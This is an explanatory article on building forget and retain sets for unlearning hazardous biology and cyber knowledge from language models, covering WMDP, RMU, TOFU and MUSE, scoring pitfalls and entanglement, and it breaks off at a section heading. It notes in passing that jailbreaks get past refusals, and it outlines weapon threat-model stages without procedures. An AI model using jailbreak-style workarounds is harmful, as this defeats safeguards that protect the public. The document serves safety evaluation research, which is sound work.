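# Designing forget and retain sets to separate hazardous from benign knowledge

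## What the forget and retain sets do in a removal experiment

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The idea grew out of privacy law. When a person asks a company to delete their records, any model the company trained on them may still hold traces, and researchers looked for ways to remove these without retraining the model from scratch. The technique now has a second use in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from huge amounts of web text, including some expert biology, chemistry and computer security that could help a person build a weapon or attack a power grid.

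Developers mostly deal with hazardous knowledge by training models to refuse harmful requests. People who find the right wording (a "jailbreak") can get past these refusals because the knowledge is still in the model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for removing the knowledge because even a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge that has been removed. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and most later work on removing hazardous knowledge uses some part of it.

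Filtering the pretraining data draws the same boundary between hazardous and benign knowledge, but before the model has learned anything. The model trains only on what passes the filter, so one rule replaces both the forget set and the retain set.

A privacy request lists the records to delete, but no such list exists for hazardous knowledge. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) call privacy the most viable use of unlearning for this reason, and contrast it with dual-use knowledge, where the same facts serve a vaccine developer and an attacker. Nobody can identify the exact documents that taught a model weapons-relevant virology, and no formula defines the subject. Because the training procedure only accepts text, experimenters collect examples of what the model should forget and what it should retain, and these examples define the boundary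 between the two for the experiment.

Forget and retain sets often only roughly represent the knowledge to be removed and kept. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) note that the forget examples need not come from the model's training data, since they stand for a general concept and the removal should carry over to similar text. They also found that earlier work often did not clearly define the boundary between the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to retain.

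### Four sets, two jobs

A removal experiment needs two text corpora for training and two sets of questions used only for evaluation. The forget corpus marks what the model should lose, and the retain corpus preserves the rest of its knowledge. The forget questions test how much of the target knowledge is gone, and the retain questions test how much of the other knowledge remains.

Two well-known experiments used very different forget and retain sets. Li and colleagues removed biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from existing models. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, used harmless stand-in knowledge instead. They had a language model invent 200 authors, with 20 question–answer pairs about each, trained a model on all of them, and then tried to make it forget some.

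| Set | Job | Li and colleagues, biology | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget corpus | Training | Research papers behind the WMDP biology questions | Pairs about 2, 10 or 20 invented authors |
| Retain corpus | Training | WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles | Pairs about the other invented authors |
| Forget questions | Scoring | 1,273 WMDP biology questions | The forget pairs again, plus reworded and false answers |
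| Retain questions | Scoring | MMLU, a general test over 57 school and professional subjects | The retain pairs again, plus questions on real authors and world facts |

The right-hand column shows where the terminology is ambiguous. In TOFU, "retain set" names both the training data and one of the scoring sets. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the retain set in principle has two parts, a "neighbor set" that resembles the forget data and a body of general knowledge, but that in some benchmarks the term covers only the neighbours. A reader who sees "no loss on the retain set" therefore has to find out which of three very different achievements it refers to: no loss on text that the training was actively protecting, on new questions from a neighbouring subject, or on a general exam.

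The meaning of a fall in the forget score also depends on whether the forget and retain sets used for training are separate from those used for scoring. Li and colleagues trained on documents and never on the WMDP questions, because they wanted removal to generalize from a limited sample to a whole domain. By contrast, the WMDP experiment in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), which lacked access to the original corpus, used the question–answer pairs themselves as the forget corpus and MMLU's auxiliary training questions as the retain corpus. With that design, a lower WMDP score may mean only that the model lost those particular pairs, and practice on similar questions helps the MMLU score.

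### What the two corpora do during training

Most methods fit one template, which Liu and colleagues set out in 2024 and which *LEAF-OPD* (2026) still used in November 2026:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. D_f is the forget corpus, D_r is the retain corpus, and 𝔼 is an average over the passages in a corpus. A loss is a number that training drives down. The forget loss, in the first term, falls as the model gets worse on the forget corpus. The retain loss, in the second term, rises when the model gets worse on the retain corpus or drifts from its old behaviour there, so it limits how much training changes the model. λ sets how much the retain loss counts. If λ is zero, the retain loss has no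 effect, and if λ is very high, the model hardly changes.

The formula has no term for knowledge that appears in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Whether the model keeps that knowledge depends on how much it shares internal mechanisms with the text in each set.

The crudest forget loss is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the forget corpus. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent alone soon makes the model produce gibberish on everything, because the loss has no lower bound and the updates never weaken. Gradient difference, as *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) describes it, combines gradient ascent on the forget corpus with ordinary training on the retain corpus. Zhang and colleagues' method, negative preference optimization (NPO),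 gives the forget loss a lower bound, so the updates from a passage fade once the model assigns it a much lower probability than the original model did.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, ignores the model's output and works on its interior. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations. RMU keeps a frozen copy of the original model beside the copy that it updates, and compares activations at one chosen layer. Write M_upd(t) and M_frozen(t) for the activations of the two copies at token t, and |x| for the number of tokens in passage x. The losses are:

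$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\big\|M_{\text{upd}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\big\|M_{\text{upd}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The vector **u** is a random unit vector, drawn once and then held fixed, and c scales it. The forget loss reaches its minimum when every token of every forget passage produces the same large, meaningless vector. Li and colleagues found that later layers cannot use oversized activations from an early layer. The retain loss is the squared distance between the new and old activations on the retain corpus, so it starts at zero and grows with any change in those activations. The weight α serves as λ. For Zephyr-7B, the smallest model in the experiment, α is large, at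 1,200, and the chosen layer is the seventh. Training changes only that layer and the two before it. To remove biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge together, the procedure alternates updates between the two subjects.

Neither of RMU's losses measures whether text is hazardous. The forget loss covers every token in a forget document, so it treats a sentence about routine laboratory practice the same way as the sentence that put the document in the corpus. The retain loss only penalizes changes to the model's activations on Wikipedia text. RMU therefore has only the contrast between the two corpora to work from, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that, with WikiText as the retain corpus, the method cannot determine exactly which knowledge to keep.

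### Reading a result

After training, the experimenters test the model on both sets of questions and compare the results with its scores from before training. On a four-choice test, a model that knows nothing about the subject will still score near 25% by guessing, so this chance level is the practical floor for forgetting.

Measuring how much knowledge a model has lost requires accounting for the accuracy it would get by guessing. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to the model Mistral-7B with the WMDP biology corpus, and accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 67.5% to 30.9%. That is a 54% drop in raw accuracy. But guessing alone would score 25%, so accuracy above chance fell from 42.5 points to 5.9, a drop of about 86%.

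Zhu and colleagues also combine both sides of the result into one score by subtracting half the average percentage fall on general tests from half the percentage fall on the forget questions. A perfect removal, which would reduce accuracy on the forget questions to chance without damaging anything else, would score about 31 in biology but only about 20 in cybersecurity, because the model started at just 41.5% on the cybersecurity questions. The biology run scored 24.5 and the matching cybersecurity run 19.7, so the cybersecurity run was almost at its maximum despite its lower score. Single-number summaries are useful for ranking settings within one subject but risky for other comparisons.

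Some experiments score the model's prediction loss on held-out text instead of its answers, so they have no guessing rate. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used a reasonable substitute, the loss of a comparison model trained on data without the target subject. They stopped each removal soon after the forget loss passed that level, reasoning that any further rise reflects general damage to the model.

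A low forget score is also limited evidence of removal. Barez and colleagues warn that methods which adjust a trained model typically mask a capability without eliminating it, so a model whose accuracy is at chance may still store the knowledge.

The scores for forgetting and retained knowledge need to be read together, because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question has forgotten perfectly but is useless, and an untouched model is undamaged but has forgotten nothing. Between these extremes, each choice of λ, learning rate and other settings gives one point on a plot of forgetting against retained knowledge. A fair way to compare results is to measure the damage at the same level of forgetting.

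High accuracy on benign questions cannot show that hazardous and benign knowledge separate cleanly when the model has forgotten little of the hazardous material. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) tests a version of the method that edits the weights directly while protecting the activation patterns that matched benign questions produce. It kept at least 99.6% accuracy on those benign questions, but WMDP cybersecurity accuracy fell only from 41.1% to 39.1% on a Gemma model, about an eighth of the distance to chance, and from 38.4% to 31.5% on a Granite model, about half.

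### Entanglement as a measured quantity

Collateral damage is the measured loss on knowledge that the model was meant to keep. A removal experiment measures entanglement as the collateral damage at a given level of forgetting. If a model can drop to chance on the forget questions and lose nothing on the retain questions, the measured entanglement between the two is zero. The more it loses on the retain questions for the same amount of forgetting, the higher the measured entanglement.

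Other papers use the word for something inside the model. *Entangled Representations* uses it for the structure that two subjects share in the network. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scores a fact, before any removal, by the strength of its connections to other facts. These may well cause collateral damage, but they are different quantities from the damage itself.

Wybitul and colleagues have the best evidence that entanglement inside the model causes damage. They trained six small models (254 million parameters) on English Wikipedia, using a procedure that keeps biology separate from other subjects for anywhere from none to all of the training steps. Then they removed biology from each model with the same data and the same three methods. For an equal rise in forget loss, the models with the best-separated biology lost roughly a quarter as much on the retain text as the most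 entangled model did, under RMU and under a form of gradient ascent. With the third method, the gap was only 1.3-fold and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training procedure may have changed other things about the models as well. But the removal data were the same for every model, so they cannot explain the difference, and some of the damage does come from how a model holds its knowledge.

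The same experiment also gives weak evidence for the other cause. Articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects nearest to biology, were in neither training corpus, and the model's performance fell more on them than on the retain text. They are closer to the target, and nothing was protecting them. Ronchetti likewise makes one claim about knowledge in the model, that dual-use entanglement is an "intrinsic geometric property" of these models, and another about the choice of data, that protection computed from generic text leaves benign knowledge near a hazard unprotected.

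When Li and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr-7B with WikiText as the retain corpus, the model's overall MMLU score barely moved, but its score on the near-domain subject of virology fell to about chance. General virology and weapons-relevant virology may be so entangled in the model that removing one removes the other. Or the model may have lost virology because nothing in the retain corpus trained it to keep that knowledge. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, and the apparent entanglement also depends on the test. An experimenter would have reported almost none after scoring the model only on overall MMLU, but a great deal after scoring it only on virology. The four sets therefore have to be designed so that experimenters can determine how much of a measured loss comes from entangled knowledge and how much from the choice of data.

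## Writing questions that stand for hazardous knowledge

The forget questions determine what counts as forgetting, so an experiment on removing hazardous knowledge needs questions that test for that knowledge. But publishing questions and answers about building biological weapons would help an attacker. When Li and colleagues began their work, the main AI companies and government institutes kept their tests private for this reason, so outside researchers had no common test for comparing removal methods. Li and colleagues published their test, but wrote questions about knowledge close to the hazard instead of the hazard itself. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

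### From threat models to questions

Academics and technical consultants in each field started from a threat model, which described the steps an attacker would have to take and where a language model could help. They then wrote multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about what the attacker would need to know for those steps.

| Subject | Questions | Stages in the threat model | Target of removal |
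|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Idea, design, building, testing, release | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Reconnaissance, weaponization, exploitation, post-exploitation | Yes |
| Chemistry | 408 | Procurement, synthesis, purification, transport, deployment | No |

The questions do not cover the stages evenly. In biology, Li and colleagues concentrated on agents that could cause a pandemic, where they expect synthetic biology to add the most risk. Questions about past weapons programmes, published research on enhanced pathogens, and viral vectors (engineered viruses that carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy) cover the idea stage. The team wrote no separate questions on release because the subject was too sensitive. Only the historical questions touch on it, so a biology score reveals little about that stage. In cybersecurity, they put the most weight on weaponization, which means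 finding a flaw in a system and writing code that exploits it. This is often the hardest part of an attack, so a model could help an unskilled attacker most there.

The current set has 3,668 questions. The first release, in March 2024, had 4,157 and came with an earlier removal method called CUT, so scores from the first weeks are not strictly comparable with later ones. According to the project's change log, which Ecosyste.ms mirrors, the team revised the set in April 2024, fixing formatting faults and cutting some cybersecurity questions that were too long to run conveniently. The team also cut some biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential" and credited people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for pointing this out.

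That last correction matters because, if a harmless question is left among the forget questions, a precise method that keeps harmless knowledge appears to have failed to forget, while a less precise method gets credit for removing knowledge it should have kept.

### Keep, test, or never publish

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is basic science, such as what the parts of a cell do or what ransomware is, and a removal method should preserve as much of it as possible. The highest is knowledge that would directly enable an attack, such as instructions for making a biological weapon or disabling a power grid, which is too dangerous to put in a public test. WMDP tests the middle level, which includes expert virology and the skills that lead up to finding software flaws. This knowledge has legitimate uses, but it also brings a person closer to the highest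 level. Li and colleagues hope that a model that loses the middle level will also lose the highest.

The questions relate to the most hazardous knowledge in three ways. Some cover a precursor, something an attacker would have to learn first. Research on enhancing known pathogens is a precursor to developing new ones, so a model that lacks knowledge of enhancement should also lack much of the knowledge needed for development. Other questions cover a component. A cyberweapon has several parts, and a model that knows nothing about the parts should be unable to help with the whole weapon. In chemistry, a single topic can contain both harmless and very sensitive questions, so some questions are neighbours, which are close to the very sensitive ones without being that sensitive themselves.

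The neighbour link looks like the weakest of these, because two facts can be neighbours in a textbook without either depending on the other, so a model could lose one and keep the other. Losing a component, by contrast, blocks any attack that requires it. In biology, Li and colleagues could at least check the connection against 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive.

Testing the middle level also affects how entangled hazardous and benign knowledge appear to be. Expert virology is closely related to general virology, so a WMDP experiment measures how well a method can separate those two. Top-level knowledge might be more specialized and easier to separate from benign knowledge, or it might depend on the same basic knowledge, and the public questions can't show which is true.

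### Offence over defence

Li and colleagues mostly chose offensive knowledge from the middle level, because removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols would hurt the people who prevent attacks. Offensive knowledge is easier to separate from defensive knowledge in some subjects than in others. They argue that a model could lose the history of biological weapons programmes without losing much that matters for developing countermeasures. Most cybersecurity knowledge, however, is useful for both attack and defence. For example, knowing how to blend in with normal network traffic helps attackers hide and helps defenders spot them.

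xAI ran into the same problem. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that purely offensive topics are far harder to identify in cybersecurity than in biology or chemistry, so xAI's cyber tests cover many skills that defenders also use. This matters for WMDP because more than half of its questions are about cybersecurity. Collateral damage in that subject may come from the questions themselves, since removing the knowledge they test would also remove things that defenders need. Li and colleagues conclude that all of WMDP's questions are useful for measuring hazardous knowledge, but that the biology set may be the best guide for removing it.

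The same reasoning led them to leave chemistry out of their removal experiments. They were unsure whether the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities, and they present this as a judgement, not a finding. They may have hesitated because their chemistry categories include benign knowledge, such as the general properties of materials, and purification and analysis, which are everyday work in any chemistry laboratory. One category also covers how people are likely to respond to an attack, which is defensive knowledge. Chemistry scores can still measure how much of this a model knows, but a low score is not obviously desirable.

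### Checking the questions

At least two experts from different organizations checked every question for quality. Li and colleagues also asked experts to flag anything they considered sensitive, and immediately dropped flagged questions. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed each question in those subjects for sensitive content. Outside lawyers helped the team assess the set against US export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations.

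Most of this work went into making the questions safe to publish. But the review missed a serious flaw in the questions as a measure of what a model knows.

### Answering without the question

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, trained language models from scratch on the rest, and used the WMDP biology questions to check what the models had failed to learn. They noticed that someone who knows no biology could get 46% of the questions right by always choosing the longest answer.

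To find the affected questions, they showed three other models the four choices without the question. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. All three models were right on 405 questions. If their successes had been independent, they would have all been right on only about 180, so they must have been responding to many of the same features of the choices.

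O'Brien and colleagues then made two cleaned versions of the set. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions, which left 868. For the second, they changed the format to a cloze test, in which the model never sees the four choices together and so can't compare them and pick the odd one out. The experimenter measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" among the choices, and removed them, which left 1,076. The cloze set still contains many of the 405, since it relies on the format to block the shortcuts.

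Accuracy falls on both versions, as these five of the seven models they compared show:

| Model | All 1,273 | The 405 shortcut questions | The 868 others | Cloze, 1,076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
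| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Accuracy for all seven models is 8 to 10 points lower on the 868 questions than on the full set, and 16 to 26 points lower in the cloze format. The ranking also changes in the cloze format. Gemma's eight-point lead over the unfiltered model disappears, and Llama drops behind Tulu.

Cheating does not necessarily explain all of this fall. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes two ways a model can answer from the choices alone. It can use a shallow cue, such as one option being unlike the rest, or it can infer the question from the options and then answer it, which takes real knowledge of the subject. The toolkit therefore counts a shortcut only when models answer correctly and the question they infer doesn't match the original. O'Brien and colleagues did not apply this test, so some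 of their 405 questions may be good ones.

Their own results also suggest that the 405 shortcut questions test some knowledge of biology. The model they trained with the lighter of two data filters scored 56.8% on these questions, against 73.3% for the unfiltered model. That is a drop of 16.5 points, compared with 9.3 points on the other 868 questions. If the 405 questions tested only a knack for spotting long answers, removing biology text from the training data would be unlikely to lower scores so much. These questions are probably also easier, which would explain part of the gap between the two groups. The cloze format can also underrate a model that knows a fact but would have worded it differently.

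### What shortcuts do to a removal result

The usual floor for forgetting is 25%, the score from blind guessing, but shortcuts let a model score higher without knowing the subject. The lightly filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues still scored 41.2% on the full set of questions and 33.9% on the cleaned set of 868. With 25% as the floor, the filter appears to have removed 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage on the full set, but 51% on the cleaned set. Some real knowledge probably got through the filter, so shortcuts probably don't explain all of the remaining advantage on either set.

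Li and colleagues report that RMU, which removes knowledge after training, lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions to 31.2%. A model that had lost only its biology knowledge could still score 46% by picking the longest answer. This isn't proof, since Zephyr may never have used that trick, but a score so close to chance suggests that RMU also disrupts the model's ability to handle multiple-choice questions on the subject at all. That would fit with how RMU scrambles activations.

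The question format can also change which method looks better. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a trained model's activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the 868 multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better on the cloze questions.

When testing for entanglement, an experimenter can push unlearning too far. Suppose the hazardous knowledge is gone but shortcuts keep the score at 35%. An experimenter who insists on 25% will keep training and damage other knowledge, and that damage will look like entanglement. A comparison model like the one Wybitul and colleagues used gives a better target, where one exists.

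O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether a filtered model might do badly because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice tests along with the biology. They trained both the unfiltered and the lightly filtered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items, after screening out hazardous biology. Each model gained about two points on the 868 questions and the gap between them stayed at just under ten, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

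The cleaned sets leave less room to measure a drop in score. The unfiltered model scores 28 points above chance on the full set but only 11 in the cloze format. For a small model, the cloze questions may be too hard to show the difference between a good removal method and a mediocre one.

### What a low or high score supports

Even a test without shortcuts would support only limited conclusions. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but not that a model with a high score could provide that help. A high-scoring model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. When Grok 4 scored 87% in biology, xAI similarly wrote that a high score means greater capability but "not necessarily increased risk".

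A low score on proxy questions is better evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge if the model has not been through unlearning. Ordinarily, proxy knowledge and hazardous knowledge should rise and fall together, since a model trained on enough virology to answer the proxy questions has probably been trained on the more dangerous material too. Unlearning can break this connection by reducing the knowledge that the proxies test while leaving the rest intact. Li and colleagues warn that using WMDP alone could create "a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

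The WMDP paper also concedes that its biology questions may reward memorization. Many came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model that remembers a sentence can do as well as one that understands the subject. Writing questions from papers published after a model's training ended would help with this, and would also help the benchmark keep up with changing threats, since WMDP is a fixed set.

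### Textbook knowledge and real capability

A broader objection is that proxy questions test textbook knowledge, but people fail to build weapons because they can't get the materials or equipment, or can't make the procedure work, rather than because they lack that knowledge.

Li and colleagues expect the obstacles posed by materials and equipment to shrink as laboratory automation and outsourcing spread, which is plausible but is a forecast. They point out that some knowledge helps an attacker get past the other obstacles, though only some of the questions test such knowledge. They also argue that knowing about more dangerous agents raises the expected harm even if the other obstacles remain. I think this is their best argument, because it doesn't depend on knowledge being the main bottleneck.

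The practical part of the objection is harder to answer, and O'Brien and colleagues accept much of it. They acknowledge that WMDP tests factual knowledge and that real capability may also require working with images and using software tools.

SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) reports in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* that the model scored 90.0% on the WMDP biology questions, 85.3% in chemistry and 90.1% in cybersecurity, but still judges that it would give only limited help to someone with training. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory work, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%, well above the 22.1% that xAI reported for human experts. Compared with the previous version, its WMDP biology score fell by about a point while its troubleshooting score rose by about two. WMDP is now too easy to track progress among the strongest models.

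The objection is therefore right that WMDP is a poor measure of how dangerous a leading model is, but it matters less when WMDP is used as a set of forget questions. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge, so a test of factual knowledge is appropriate, as long as nobody takes a 30-point drop in score to mean an equal drop in risk. Li and colleagues suggest that open-ended conversations may be a better way to assess future models. Multiple-choice questions are still much easier to score, and they work on models without chat training, such as those O'Brien and colleagues built.

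## Using fictional, copyrighted or ordinary knowledge in place of hazards

Proxy questions let researchers test knowledge close to a hazard, but researchers still can't publish the hazard itself or find out exactly where a model learned it. Many experiments avoid both problems by removing a harmless stand-in, such as the plot of a novel or the history of the Challenger disaster. Anyone can read the whole forget corpus and all the questions. If the researchers also made up the knowledge, they know that the forget corpus contains everything the model ever saw about it. Stand-ins are now the norm. *K-Bench* (2026) lists TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three benchmarks that dominate current evaluation, and only WMDP contains anything close to a hazard.

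### Building the stand-ins

Maini and colleagues wanted TOFU's 200 invented authors to resemble a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and asks for deletion. They had GPT-4 write the biographies, but those in a trial batch of 50 were too alike. Most of the authors were born in the 1970s, and their book titles often included "echoes" and "shadows". Patterns like these come from GPT-4's training data, so a model might partly predict them before it is trained on the biographies. The team therefore specified details such as each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in the prompt, and took title words from a list of real books.

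In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter novels, which it had learned about in pretraining. Their forget corpus was 2.1 million tokens of the novels plus 1 million tokens of generated discussions, blog posts and wiki-style entries. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 distinctive expressions and a generic substitute for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They then trained the model to continue the original text much as it would continue the generic version. Its familiarity score on 300 test prompts fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and its score on each general test fell by no more than three points. Maini and colleagues cite later work that found the method had not completely removed the information.

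*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same novels, but starts with a model that had not seen them in pretraining and fine-tunes it on them. The forget set is 1.1 million tokens of the novels, and the retain set is 0.5 million tokens from a fan encyclopedia about the same fictional world. A second task uses BBC news articles published after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these articles, which all postdate the model's release.

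For *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia as forget targets, so that almost any model could already answer questions about them. GPT-4 drafted questions from each person's page, and the team kept the 13,131 that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. Another 11,379 questions cover neighbouring subjects linked from the person's page. *RWKU* gives the experimenter only the person's name, with no forget or retain corpus, and Jin and colleagues suggest having the original model generate the forget text.

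Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, also released the stand-ins closest to it, three tasks that remove economics, law or physics from a model and keep the other subjects in MMLU. They chose subjects that seemed relatively separate from the rest of the test and had more than 1,000 questions to score. The forget corpora are paragraphs from openly licensed textbooks, from high-school to graduate level, without most of the equations and exercises.

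These designs differ from one another, and from WMDP, in four ways that affect how hard removal is:

| Target | Where the model learned it | Ties to other knowledge | Retrained reference model | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU authors | Fine-tuning | Few | Yes | Facts |
| Novels, Eldan and Russinovich | Pretraining | Many, but with distinctive names | No | Facts and style |
| Novels, Lee and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Fan encyclopedia | Yes | Wording and facts |
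| BBC news, Lee and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Real people and events | Yes | Wording and facts |
| RWKU people | Pretraining | Many | No | Facts |
| MMLU subjects | Pretraining | Many | No | Facts and some skill |
| WMDP | Pretraining | Many | Only for specially built models | Facts and some skill |

### Recently taught or learned in pretraining

Knowledge from fine-tuning seems to be much easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) paired real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, then fine-tuned the invented half of each pair into two models that handle images and text. They ran negative preference optimization on both halves with identical settings. Accuracy on the invented targets collapsed within the first pass over the data, while accuracy on the real ones fell far more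 slowly. A method could therefore appear fast and clean on TOFU but remove little of the virology that a model learned in pretraining.

Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. For fine-tuned knowledge, collateral damage can be zero, because restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes the target. For pretrained knowledge they prove a lower bound:

$$C \ge a\gamma^2 - b\gamma$$

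C is the collateral damage and γ is how far the target score has to fall. The constants a and b come from the proof's assumptions, which also ensure the bound is positive. Because γ is squared in the first term, the lower bound on damage eventually grows faster than the amount of forgetting.

The bound holds only under those assumptions, and its size depends on constants that would need to be estimated for a real model. Restoring the weights from before fine-tuning can also remove knowledge that should be kept. In TOFU, the model learns about the fictional authors to keep and those to forget in the same fine-tuning, so restoring the old weights would remove both. The experiment is stronger evidence than the bound, though it used pictures of people and places and nobody has repeated it with hazardous text.

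### Isolated or woven into other knowledge

A TOFU experiment removes whole authors, so a method can pass by erasing everything about a person. Hazardous knowledge rarely divides by subject this way, since the same virus can appear in both dangerous and routine facts. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, built a stand-in that reproduces this overlap. They taught a small Llama model the occupation and university major of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their majors. RMU reduced accuracy on occupations to near chance (12.5%, with eight possible answers), but accuracy on majors fell from 99% to 19%. More tuning did not fix this. Their own method, PINT, kept accuracy on majors at 97%. It makes the model's internal state uninformative about the next word of the forget text without pushing every state to the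 same point, as RMU does.

The MMLU tasks test the same property with real subjects. Li and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr-7B and also scored a closely related subject for each:

| Removed subject | Accuracy on it | Related subject | Accuracy on that | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | High-school and college mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% | 58.6% → 57.1% |
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% | 58.6% → 54.5% |
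| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% | 58.6% → 55.0% |

Removing law also cost Zephyr about three-quarters of its above-chance accuracy on jurisprudence, the theory of law, which it was supposed to keep. Its accuracy in mathematics fell by only 5.4 points, which Li and colleagues describe as small, but it had started less than 10 points above chance, so it lost more than half of that margin. Zephyr retained only econometrics fairly well. Most of these losses don't show up in the whole-test scores, which also include the removed subjects, so part of each drop in those scores was intended.

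Li and colleagues had picked these subjects for being relatively separate, but separation from most of a general exam evidently doesn't protect closely related subjects. Expert judgement about where a subject ends is a poor substitute for measurement. The law result also looks a lot like the loss of virology in the WMDP experiment. Testing RMU only on TOFU would have given no reason to expect either result.

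### With or without a retrained reference

A retrained reference is a model trained the same way but without the forget set, so it shows what perfect removal would look like. Producing one for TOFU or MUSE takes little compute because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. Retraining a large model from scratch without hazardous biology takes far more, although O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models come close to such a reference.

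Maini and colleagues use their reference to judge forgetting with a truth ratio:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

For a question q, ã is a reworded correct answer and A is a set of five wrong answers in the same style. P is the probability the model gives to an answer, and the exponents adjust for answer length. A model that has retained the fact gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, so its ratio is low. The experimenter computes the ratio for every forget question in both the unlearned model and the reference model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the two sets of ratios differ. An unlearning method fails if it leaves the fact in place or if it pushes the probability of the correct answer too low.

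The MUSE news results show why it helps to compare against a reference model that never read the forget articles. Before removal, the original model scored 63.9 on questions about those articles, measured by word overlap with the right answer. The reference scored 33.1, so the target for removal is about 33 rather than zero. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text came close, at 31.0, but it also lowered the model's score on the retained articles from 55.2 to 27.3. The reference scored 55.0 on those articles. A model can evidently lack the forget articles and still know the others, so the damage came from the removal process and was not a necessary result of forgetting.

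An experimenter who saw the same two drops in score when unlearning a hazard could easily blame entanglement. The reference model also affects when training stops, because Lee and colleagues ended each run once its retain score fell below the reference's. Most WMDP experiments have no equivalent rule, so a method that works well on MUSE may remove too much when applied to biology.

### Facts, wording or skill

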